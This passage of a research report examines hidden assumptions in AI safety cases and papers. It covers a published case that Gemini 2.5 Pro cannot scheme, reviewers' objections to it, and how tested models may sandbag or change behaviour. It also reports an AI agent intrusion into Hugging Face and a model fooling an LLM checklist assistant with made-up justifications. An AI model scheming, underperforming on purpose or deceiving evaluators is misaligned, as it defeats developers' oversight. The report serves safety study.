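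| The proxy tasks are a good measure of the precursor capabilities | Much the same as for existing models |
| Dangerous capabilities cannot appear without the precursors | Not rigorously |
| Evaluators have brought out the precursor capabilities | Much the same as for existing models |
| Precursors appear early enough for evaluators to catch them | No |
| Evaluators track everything that makes models more capable | Perhaps, if developers report honestly |
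| Forecasts of future capabilities are accurate | Not without a track record, which does not exist |

Developers can currently test mainly their assumptions about human misuse of existing models, and whether they are tracking what makes models more capable. Assumptions about misuse are easier to test because developers can give evaluators more access than an attacker would have, such as a version of the model without safety training. If the evaluators still can't get the model to do something dangerous, an attacker with ordinary access probably can't either. Assumptions about a model acting on its own are harder to test because evaluators have to find the true limit of its capabilities, and the model might underperform on purpose.

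Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, and have outside experts review the justifications. If the justifications are inadequate, development should stop. Several of the assumptions could not be justified when they wrote, so a regulator who applied this rule strictly would have had to halt frontier development immediately. A milder rule would use the assumptions to limit what developers may claim. Barnett and Thiergart argue that without the justifications, nobody should draw conclusions about a model's capabilities beyond the specific tests.

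### What developers' frameworks disclose

A *frontier safety framework* is a company's published policy for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. California requires large developers to publish one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

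One criterion is how clearly a framework outlines the key assumptions that its *assurance processes* need in order to work. These are the methods a company would use to show that a model will not cause harm even though it has dangerous capabilities. One company scored 50%, one scored 25%, six scored 10% and four scored zero. Anthropic had the highest overall score but only 10% on this criterion. The study gives the criterion just 0.75% of the overall score, so whether a company states these assumptions has almost no effect on its ranking.

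The scores measure published commitments, not their quality or what companies do internally, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. Frameworks also change, and Anthropic released a new version of its policy while the researchers were finishing the study.

Some changes make it less certain that a company will revisit its assumptions. In its earlier framework, Google DeepMind said it would update its safety cases through adversarial testing and revised threat models. Under the later version, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" based on monitoring after release. Stelling and colleagues accept that this flexibility may suit a company still learning how to manage these risks, but it gives outsiders less to check.

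Google DeepMind was more explicit in a 2025 research report, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out five assumptions about AI development:

- Developers will continue to build advanced AI within the current paradigm.
- AI capabilities will not stop at the human level.
- The timing of very capable AI is uncertain.
- AI may speed up its own development.
- Capabilities will grow roughly continuously as computing power and research effort increase, without large sudden jumps.

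Google DeepMind's report uses the assumption of continuity to argue that researchers can test and correct their methods as models improve. Barnett and Thiergart doubt a closely related assumption, that warning signs will appear early enough. Because Google DeepMind states its assumption, readers can see the disagreement and check both views against how models develop. However, the report's five assumptions concern the general course of AI development, so a reader who accepts them all still needs separate reasons to trust a particular test or safeguard.

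### Reviewing a published safety case

Google DeepMind has also published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025. It concerns *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The argument has two parts:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of a top human and at least a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both.

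Google DeepMind supports the first part by comparing the model with human employees. It argues that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do so.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers led by Stephen Barrett examine every element of the argument for defeaters (reasons to doubt it). They challenge the comparison with employees by citing software failures that involved no stealth. Their main example is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Another is the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after deploying faulty code.

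Knight Capital's loss and the CrowdStrike outage were both accidents, so they do not show that deliberate sabotage would have escaped notice. Knight Capital's loss was also below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. The CrowdStrike outage is still strong evidence against the broad claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm.

The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on Google DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack these abilities in deployment. They praised the case as unusually explicit and attributed its gaps to the state of the field. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or intended it only as research.

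In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), a team that again included Barrett and Robin Bloomfield asked whether a customer could rely on the same case. They invented a company, RobotCorp, that makes robots for shared workplaces and wants a Gemini 2.5 agent to write the robots' software. They went through each part of the argument, such as a claim or a warrant, and sorted the simplifications they found into three categories.

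| Category | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Felicitous falsehood | A simplification that is not literally true, but is close enough to the truth to help people understand the system | Treating an AI system as one whose learned goals nobody can fully inspect or list (from a separate trial on the argument that superintelligence would cause human extinction) |
| Useful assumption | A statement accepted for the sake of reasoning, whether or not it is true | Assuming that the coding agent is misaligned (this fits the definition, though the study does not label it this way) |
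| Defeater | A simplification without enough support, which the case has to answer or drop | Treating human stealth and AI stealth as equivalent |

Barrett and colleagues found four candidate felicitous falsehoods in Google DeepMind's argument, but none qualified. They called the equivalence of human and AI stealth an "unvalidated assumption" because an AI system might use strategies that no human would. They said the same of a three-part definition of situational awareness, which the argument treats as complete without evidence. They rejected the assumption that every harmful path requires both stealth and situational awareness.

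The remaining candidate assumption was that oversight works as well on AI systems as on people. Barrett and colleagues withdrew it because it contained no measurable quantity. They instead specified an adversary that writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, and the minimum share of its deliberately harmful changes that the safeguards must catch. Engineers could test this by planting such changes, but nobody has yet done so.

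The RobotCorp case had 18 defeaters, which Barrett and colleagues grouped by the part of the argument they affect:

- **Control** (4 defeaters): for example, the agent may act faster than people can respond.
- **Inability** (11): for example, a model that recognises a test may change its behaviour.
- **Structural** (3): for example, nobody had derived the target that the chance of unacceptable harm in three months be below 1 in 10,000.

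Barrett and colleagues also point out that Google DeepMind's "inability" case is arguably a control case, because it relies on oversight inside Google. A customer who buys the model doesn't get that oversight. They therefore recommend that developers supply models with a list of the conditions under which the safety claims hold, as makers of safety-critical car and railway components do.

Even a better inability case might not stay valid for long. They expect that such arguments will probably stop working for the most capable systems, citing the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026.

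### Do explicit lists improve decisions?

A plan can depend on hundreds of assumptions, and someone who receives all of them may overlook the few that matter. Dewar and colleagues agree that 2,000 would be too many. They advise planners to include doubtful cases at first, then concentrate on the assumptions that are both important and likely to fail. If the list is still too long, the organisation's leaders should help decide what to cut. Barrett and colleagues also check whether the decision-maker understands each assumption and whether the decision depends on it. A gap in understanding does harm only if the decision depends on that assumption.

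Their analysis changed the imaginary company's decision in the RobotCorp trial from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more safeguards and evidence. But the trial was a role-playing exercise by people who had helped to develop the method, and it had no comparison group. There is also little evidence from real organisations. Dewar acknowledges that it is hard to measure how many surprises assumption-based planning has prevented, and describes a manufacturer that took continued economic growth for granted in its plans. Its head of planning agreed in late 2000 to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had fully done so.

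A more serious objection is that a detailed safety case can create false confidence. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate numerical measures of confidence to create "an illusion of rigor". The RobotCorp case could easily give a reader that impression. It assigns half of its 1 in 10,000 limit to harm involving human malice and splits the other half equally between scheming and mistakes, which leaves 1 in 40,000 for scheming. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody has derived the original limit or gathered evidence that the proposed safeguards can meet it.

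Defenders of safety cases reply that an explicit case at least exposes such weaknesses, as when Barrett and colleagues listed the missing derivation as a defeater. *Defeater Cards* recommends recording the reason whenever someone dismisses a defeater, so that reviewers can check it. Clymer and colleagues recommend reviewing each safety case alongside a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. These remedies work only if reviewers are willing to reject a case and decision-makers act on the rejection. Otherwise, publishing a list of unjustified assumptions may only make a weak argument look thorough.

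The hardest objection to answer is that a list of assumptions omits any that nobody thought of. Dewar and colleagues concede that planners can never know when their list is complete, but expect it to improve each time they repeat the exercise. Dewar also suggests presenting the list with the words "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", because newcomers often notice what is missing. Barrett and colleagues found gaps in their safety case by comparing it with British government guidance on human insiders. For example, they had not considered that an AI agent might manipulate employees.

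Few companies commit to looking for previously unknown risks. In Stelling and colleagues' assessment, nine of the twelve companies scored zero on this, and none scored above 10%. An earlier OpenAI framework included a dedicated workstream for finding new categories of risk.

Even a thorough search finds only what people can imagine, and Barnett and Thiergart warn that an AI system may notice ways to cause harm that humans miss. Some safeguards depend less on a complete list, such as the physical limits on the robot in RobotCorp's plan, which no software can override. These would reduce the harm from dangerous code whatever its cause. The plan still assumes that code written by the agent can't change the limits, but engineers can test that on the robot.

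## How should a reviewer bring hidden assumptions to light?

Dewar's point that newcomers often notice what planners have missed also applies to research papers, where the reviewer is the newcomer. A reviewer can find many hidden assumptions by listing everything a method receives and comparing the list with what the authors claim. Responding fairly is harder. Every method has assumptions, and a reviewer who punishes authors for stating theirs gives them a reason to omit such statements next time.

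### A procedure in seven steps

1. Copy out the assumption-free claim word for word, and note where it appears. "No prior knowledge" will mislead more people in an abstract than in a discussion of related work.
2. List every input the algorithm receives. The pseudocode usually names some of them. Labels, thresholds, resets, simulators and settings chosen on a validation set may appear only in the experiments section, an appendix or the code.
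3. Compare the conditions of each theorem with the code and the experiments, to check that the algorithm with the proof is the one that ran.
4. Note every change the authors made to a standard benchmark, and ask whether it makes an assumption true.
5. Describe two worlds that the method cannot tell apart but that need different actions.
6. For each assumption on the list, ask for the smallest experiment that would break it.
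7. Propose wording that names both what the method removes and what it still needs.

For step 2, it helps to look for phrases such as "as is standard", "mild conditions" and "regularity conditions". They often replace a list of assumptions that only specialists know. SafeOpt's abstract, for example, mentions only "regularity conditions", although the proof needs a known bound on the norm.

SafeOpt also shows why step 3 matters, since its implementations use a hand-picked *β* that the safety theorem does not cover. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, give an example from outside safety research. The paper that introduced Adam, a popular algorithm for training neural networks, is mainly about non-convex problems, but it includes a theorem that covers only convex ones, roughly those with a single valley to descend into, and the proof of that theorem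 was also wrong.

Step 5 uses the closed-door argument to find hidden assumptions. If the authors reply that their method can tell the two worlds apart, the information it uses to do so belongs on the list from step 2.

The wording in step 7 can be short. For the warehouse alarm, a reviewer might suggest writing, "The alarm learns without labelled accidents, but we used 40 recorded near misses to choose between versions."

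### Reviewing an agent that asks for help

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) study an agent that has to avoid irreparable mistakes. At each step the agent observes an input, then either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates what to do. Each step's *payoff* is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that step, and the product of all the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Plaut and colleagues prove that as the number of steps, *T*, grows, the gap between the agent's safety and the mentor's shrinks to zero, while the agent asks for help in a smaller and smaller share of steps.

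**The claim.** In Section 2, on related work, they write that their agent "has no prior knowledge, is never reset, and never observes payoffs".

**The inputs.** The algorithm starts from a *policy class*, a set of candidate policies that includes the mentor's. Each step works roughly as follows:

1. Pick a policy from a finite list that approximates the class, favouring policies that have agreed with the mentor so far.
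2. With a fixed probability, ask the mentor, and lower the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
3. Otherwise, look for an earlier input, close to this one, for which the mentor chose the action that the policy now proposes. If there is one, take that action. If not, ask the mentor.

The table lists what the agent and its guarantee need, and where Plaut and colleagues state it.

| Requirement | Where the paper states it | In the title or abstract? |
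| --- | --- | --- |
| A mentor who answers whenever asked | Title, abstract, Sections 1.1 and 3 | Yes |
| A mentor whose chance of avoiding catastrophe never falls below some fixed level above zero | Section 3 | No |
| *Local generalization*: what the mentor does for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input | Abstract, Sections 1.2, 3, 5.2 and 6 | Yes |
| A way to measure the distance between inputs | Sections 1.2, 5.2 and 6 | No |
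| A policy class that contains the mentor's policy and is simple enough to learn | Abstract and Section 5 | Yes |
| Knowledge of that class | Section 5.3 and the algorithm's list of inputs | No |
| For some policy classes, inputs that are not too concentrated in any small region | Sections 1.3, 3 and 5 | No |

The four requirements marked "No" are hidden assumptions by this report's definition, although all of them are easy to find in the paper's body. The algorithm also receives *T*, but a standard trick removes the need for it.

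**The theorem's conditions.** The guarantee compares the agent with the mentor, so the agent can inherit the mentor's weaknesses. A mentor who avoids catastrophe with probability 0.9999 at each step has a 37% chance of avoiding it for 10,000 steps, and so does an agent that copies this mentor perfectly. Plaut and colleagues respond that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, perhaps nobody should build the application.

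How quickly the agent becomes self-sufficient depends on *n*, the number of features that describe an input. With the settings in the main theorem, the probability of asking the mentor in step 2 of the algorithm is *T*^(−1/(4*n* + 2)), where *T* is the number of steps. With one feature and a million steps, the probability is 10%. With ten features it is 72%, and the agent would need 10⁴² steps to bring it down to 10%. The theorem is still correct, because it describes what happens as *T* grows without limit, but a hospital with a million X-rays to read would save its doctors little work.

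In their follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that similar bounds are "only barely sublinear" when there are many features.

**Benchmarks.** The paper is purely mathematical, so there are no altered benchmarks to report.

Plaut and colleagues illustrate local generalization with X-rays. If it is safe to ignore a 3 mm spot, it is probably safe to ignore a slightly larger one. Suppose the mentor has ignored a 3 mm spot, and the next patient's spot is slightly larger but close enough in size to count as familiar. Now compare two possible worlds. In world A, the risk rises gradually with size. In world B, every spot above 3 mm is dangerous. The agent has received the same information in both worlds, so it ignores the spot in both unless it happens to make a random check.

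Plaut and colleagues discuss this case and reply that in world B the two spots are not really similar, and that a better description of the inputs would place them far apart. The agent doesn't need that description, only the distances it implies. That is a weaker requirement, but whoever supplies the distances must still know that something changes at 3 mm, so the information that separates the two worlds is in the distance measure.

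### Why the policy class matters

The policy class is the easiest of these assumptions to overlook, and the paper contains a proof that some such limit is necessary. Plaut and colleagues describe a family of worlds in which each input is a number between 0 and 1, a range divided into many short sections. In each section, a coin flip decides which of two actions is completely safe and which carries a small risk. The mentor always picks the safe action, but asking about one section gives no information about the others.

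Suppose there are 1,000 sections, and an agent asks 100 questions in 10,000 steps. At least 900 sections remain unexplored, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them. If each wrong action has, on average, a 1 in 4,000 chance of causing catastrophe, the agent has about a one in three chance of avoiding it.

Asking more questions does not help if the number of steps grows faster. With 1,000 questions in a million steps, the same construction uses about 32,000 sections. Each wrong action is less risky, but the agent's chance falls to about 2%. That chance approaches zero as *T* grows for any agent that asks in a shrinking share of steps.

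The mentor in these worlds is perfect and local generalization holds, but the agent fails because any pattern of coin flips is possible. A sufficiently simple policy class rules out most of these patterns, so the agent can learn about sections it has never asked about. The class therefore contains real knowledge about what the mentor might do.

Plaut and colleagues also prove that, even with a simple policy class, avoiding catastrophe is impossible without local generalization. They explain what their assumptions are for more clearly than most papers do.

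### The smallest useful experiments

A reviewer could suggest three simulations, none of which needs real X-rays:

- **A mentor outside the class.** Let every policy in the class judge spots by size alone, while the mentor also reacts to small spots with irregular edges. Count how often the agent disagrees with the mentor. The proof limits the number of such mistakes only if the class contains the mentor's policy.
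- **A misleading distance.** Place a sharp safety boundary between inputs that the distance measure treats as close, then move the boundary and record how the agent's safety changes.
- **A realistic length of time.** Run the agent with one, five and ten features for as many steps as a user could expect, and report how often it asks for help.

These experiments would show users how the agent behaves when an assumption fails, but the theorem doesn't depend on them. A reviewer of a theory paper should probably suggest them without making them a condition of acceptance.

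*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), reports related experiments on agents that learn the wrong goal in training and then pursue it in new surroundings. The researchers asked whether such agents do better if they can ask for help when uncertain. They answered "mostly yes", but found substantial weaknesses in current methods.

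### The review comment

The last step is to propose wording. A fair comment on the phrase might read:

> You make clear in the title and abstract that the agent relies on a mentor, and in the abstract you also mention transfer between similar inputs. In Section 5.3 you state that the algorithm needs to know the policy class. I have no objection to these assumptions, and your impossibility results explain well why the agent needs them. However, in Section 2 you write that the agent "has no prior knowledge", which is right only in comparison with agents that know a safe policy from the start. Your agent starts with a policy class that contains the mentor's policy, and with a distance measure that reflects which differences between inputs matter for safety. Would you consider writing "Our agent does not start with a safe policy, does not rely on resets and never observes payoffs. It does start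 with a policy class that contains the mentor's policy and a way to measure distances between inputs"? This request does not affect my score.

A harsher reviewer could have used the same facts to accuse Plaut and colleagues of claiming no prior knowledge and then assuming a mentor, a policy class and a distance measure. Every part of that would be true, but it would falsely suggest that they had concealed something. They make the claim in a comparison with two earlier papers whose agents know a strictly safe policy, return periodically to a starting state and observe the costs of their actions. Learning theorists almost always give the learner a set of candidates, such as a policy class, and few of them would call it prior knowledge.

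The abstract has also improved. The January 2025 version did not mention transfer between similar inputs. The ICML version, published later that year, adds a sentence of only twelve words about it. The conference slides by Plaut and colleagues also present the mentor and local generalization as parts of the model.

The phrase is still worth a comment because people may repeat it without the comparison, as the introduction to the follow-up does. A few pages later, Plaut and colleagues narrow the phrase to no prior knowledge "of the environment", and their conclusion lists full observability, a known policy class and perfect distance measurements as limitations. The narrower phrase is better, although the distance measure still contains some knowledge of the environment.

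Reviewers should also check summaries written for the public. The lay summary on the conference's page for *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* describes an algorithm that avoids catastrophe "under some mild conditions". A hospital manager reading this could not guess that one condition is a mentor who almost never makes a fatal mistake.

### Questions for the four recurring assumptions

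The table lists questions and tests for the four assumptions from the warehouse example. The last column gives an earlier case where asking the question would have helped a reader.

| Assumption | Question for the authors | Small test | Earlier case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abstraction | Could two situations with the same description need different actions? | Collect pairs of situations that the abstraction merges, and compare the safe action in each | The one-metre grid in the warehouse |
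| Observability | Who or what observes the facts that decide whether an outcome is safe? | Hide one of those facts from the shield, monitor or evaluator, and measure safety again | Evaluators who see only an installation log |
| Stationarity | What must stay the same between calibration and use? | Calibrate on early data and test on later data, or change one setting of the model | Conformal prediction at a different temperature |
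| Labelled failures | Where did examples of failure enter, including the choice of settings? | Tune again without the labels, or with a different kind of failure | Just Train Twice without group labels for validation |

The answers often show that an assumption has moved from one component to another. For example, the answer to the question about observability may be that a learned shield relies on a function that labels every state as safe or unsafe. The reviewer should then ask the same question about that function.

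### How well does peer review catch unsupported claims?

Unsupported claims do get through peer review. Lipton and Steinhardt discuss a well-known paper that reported "dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer". The classifier had a low error rate on test images from the same source as its training images, but dermatologists must handle unpredictable changes. The comparison, which the paper's title repeats, therefore depends on an unstated assumption of stationarity.

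They also trace how a guess can come to be treated as fact. The researchers who introduced batch normalization, a technique for training neural networks, said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", but never specified how to measure that shift. A later paper nevertheless called the problem "well-known". Some research suggests the explanation is wrong.

Lipton and Steinhardt argue from examples, several from their own papers. They took the others mainly from established researchers they admire, to avoid singling out students. Their essay therefore shows that such claims can pass review, but not how often they do. They think the problem is growing but describe this view as speculation.

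Reviewers sometimes notice strong assumptions and accept the paper anyway. According to one published NeurIPS meta-review (a summary of the reviewers' opinions), concerns about "strong assumptions" remained after the authors replied. All four reviewers still recommended acceptance, and the meta-reviewer asked the authors to make the clarifications they had promised. This is a sensible outcome if the authors do so.

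### What checklists add

Checklists put some of the reviewer's questions to the authors before submission. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, reprint the one that NeurIPS used in 2024. Besides asking for important assumptions in the abstract and introduction, it has several instructions that match steps in the procedure:

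- State or reference all assumptions in the statement of each theorem.
- Point out strong assumptions, and discuss how well the results hold up when those assumptions fail.
- Consider how the assumptions might fail in practice, and what would follow.
- Specify how the data were split and how the settings were chosen.

The checklist also warns that empirical results "often depend on implicit assumptions, which should be articulated". Authors who follow it carefully would disclose most of the assumptions in the table above. But authors fill it in themselves, and those who have not noticed an assumption can honestly answer "Yes".

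Goldberg and colleagues tested whether a language model could check the checklist answers. Before the 2024 deadline, volunteers submitted 234 papers with completed checklists to an assistant based on GPT-4. For each of the 15 questions, the assistant received the authors' answer, their justification and the text of the paper. It wrote feedback and marked the answer as satisfactory or in need of improvement. Only the authors received the results.

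One published example shows how such an assistant can help. Researchers reporting an observational study had answered that the question about theorems did not apply to them. The assistant agreed, but suggested that they set out the assumptions behind their statistical models, as a good reviewer might have.

About 70% of authors who answered the survey afterwards found the assistant useful, and about 70% planned to change something, but the survey received only 78 responses. Of the 52 responses that described problems, 20 mentioned inaccuracy and 14 excessive strictness. Many of the complaints about inaccuracy were that the assistant had asked for something already in the paper.

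The results are less encouraging for finding hidden assumptions. The assistant marked at least 8 of the 15 answers as needing improvement for every submission, and 12 or more for over half of them. Criticism that nearly every paper receives does little to identify the ones with serious gaps. The assistant also processed only the beginning of papers longer than 15,000 words, so it could miss an assumption in an appendix. Of the 35 responses that described specific changes, 14 promised fuller justifications in the checklist, and at most two mentioned a better discussion of limitations.

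Authors could also deceive the assistant. Goldberg and colleagues gave another language model three attempts per paper to rewrite the justifications, without changing the paper itself. Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new justifications linked to a made-up code repository or described hardware not mentioned in the paper, and the assistant accepted them.

GPT-4 is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the inaccuracy figures are probably out of date. Better models may also be harder to fool, but authors will have better models too. A conference could make the AI system harder to fool by having it list the assumptions itself from the paper and code, without reading the authors' justifications.

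### Can AI reviewers find what authors leave out?

In *ReviewerGPT* (2023), an early test of AI reviewers, Liu and Shah inserted errors into short papers and asked language models to find them. According to Goldberg and colleagues, GPT-4 found the error more than half the time. In a separate test on three full papers, it found the error reliably in one, occasionally in another and never in the third. Liu and Shah also wrote ten pairs of abstracts, each with one clearly stronger than the other, and GPT-4 did no better than chance at picking the stronger one.

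These tests involved few papers, and the model was told to look for errors. A paper can have a hidden assumption even if every sentence and every step of the proof is correct, because the problem is a condition missing from the claim. Skill at finding errors may therefore not transfer to finding hidden assumptions.

Neither the checklist trial nor the tests with inserted errors measured how many hidden assumptions a reviewer finds. Researchers could measure this by taking papers that state an important assumption, deleting every mention of it, and counting how many human and AI reviewers notice that something is missing. They would also need to count false alarms, since a reviewer who lists 50 possible assumptions for every paper will usually include the right one.

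In 2025, ICML began publishing the reviews of accepted papers. Researchers could use these to find out how often reviewers ask about conditions that appear in a paper's theorems but not in its abstract.

### Time, candour and impossible demands

The full procedure takes much longer than an ordinary reading. Lipton and Steinhardt already worry that overworked reviewers lack the time to notice every problem, and they warn that experienced ones may fall back on a "check-list" mentality, which rewards papers that follow a formula over more original ones. A seven-step procedure could make this worse if reviewers apply it mechanically.

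Reviewers can therefore reasonably do only steps 1, 2 and 7 for most papers, and save the rest for claims that someone might rely on for safety. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that authors ask themselves whether they would rely on an explanation to get a system to work. Reviewers can ask the same about an assumption-free claim. If an engineer might leave out a sensor or a human supervisor because of the claim, the remaining steps are worth the extra hours.

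Candid authors risk lower scores because their papers give reviewers a ready-made list of objections. The NeurIPS checklist acknowledges that authors may fear this and promises that reviewers will be instructed not to penalise honesty about limitations. Lipton and Steinhardt propose that reviewers ask whether they might have accepted a less thorough version of the same paper. The equivalent question for assumptions is whether the reviewer would have raised the objection if the paper had not mentioned the assumption. If not, the reviewer is punishing disclosure, and should at least look for unstated assumptions in the other papers under review before lowering the score.

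Reviewers also sometimes ask for the impossible. It would be unreasonable to reject the work of Plaut and colleagues because the agent needs outside help, since they prove that an agent cannot avoid catastrophe by trial and error alone. A reviewer can object more usefully by naming a different assumption that would serve the same purpose and is easier to check. In safe Bayesian optimisation, for example, Fiedler and colleagues replaced the bound on the norm with a limit on the slope.

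High standards can also delay good ideas. Lipton and Steinhardt cite the breakthrough paper on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark. It combined several techniques without testing them separately, and some later proved unnecessary. The experiments took so much computing at the time that waiting for those tests might not have been worth it. Waiting may also not be worth it for an experiment that breaks an assumption, particularly if it needs a real robot or patients. Making a sentence in the abstract more accurate takes almost no effort, so reviewers can insist on it even when the experiment has to wait.
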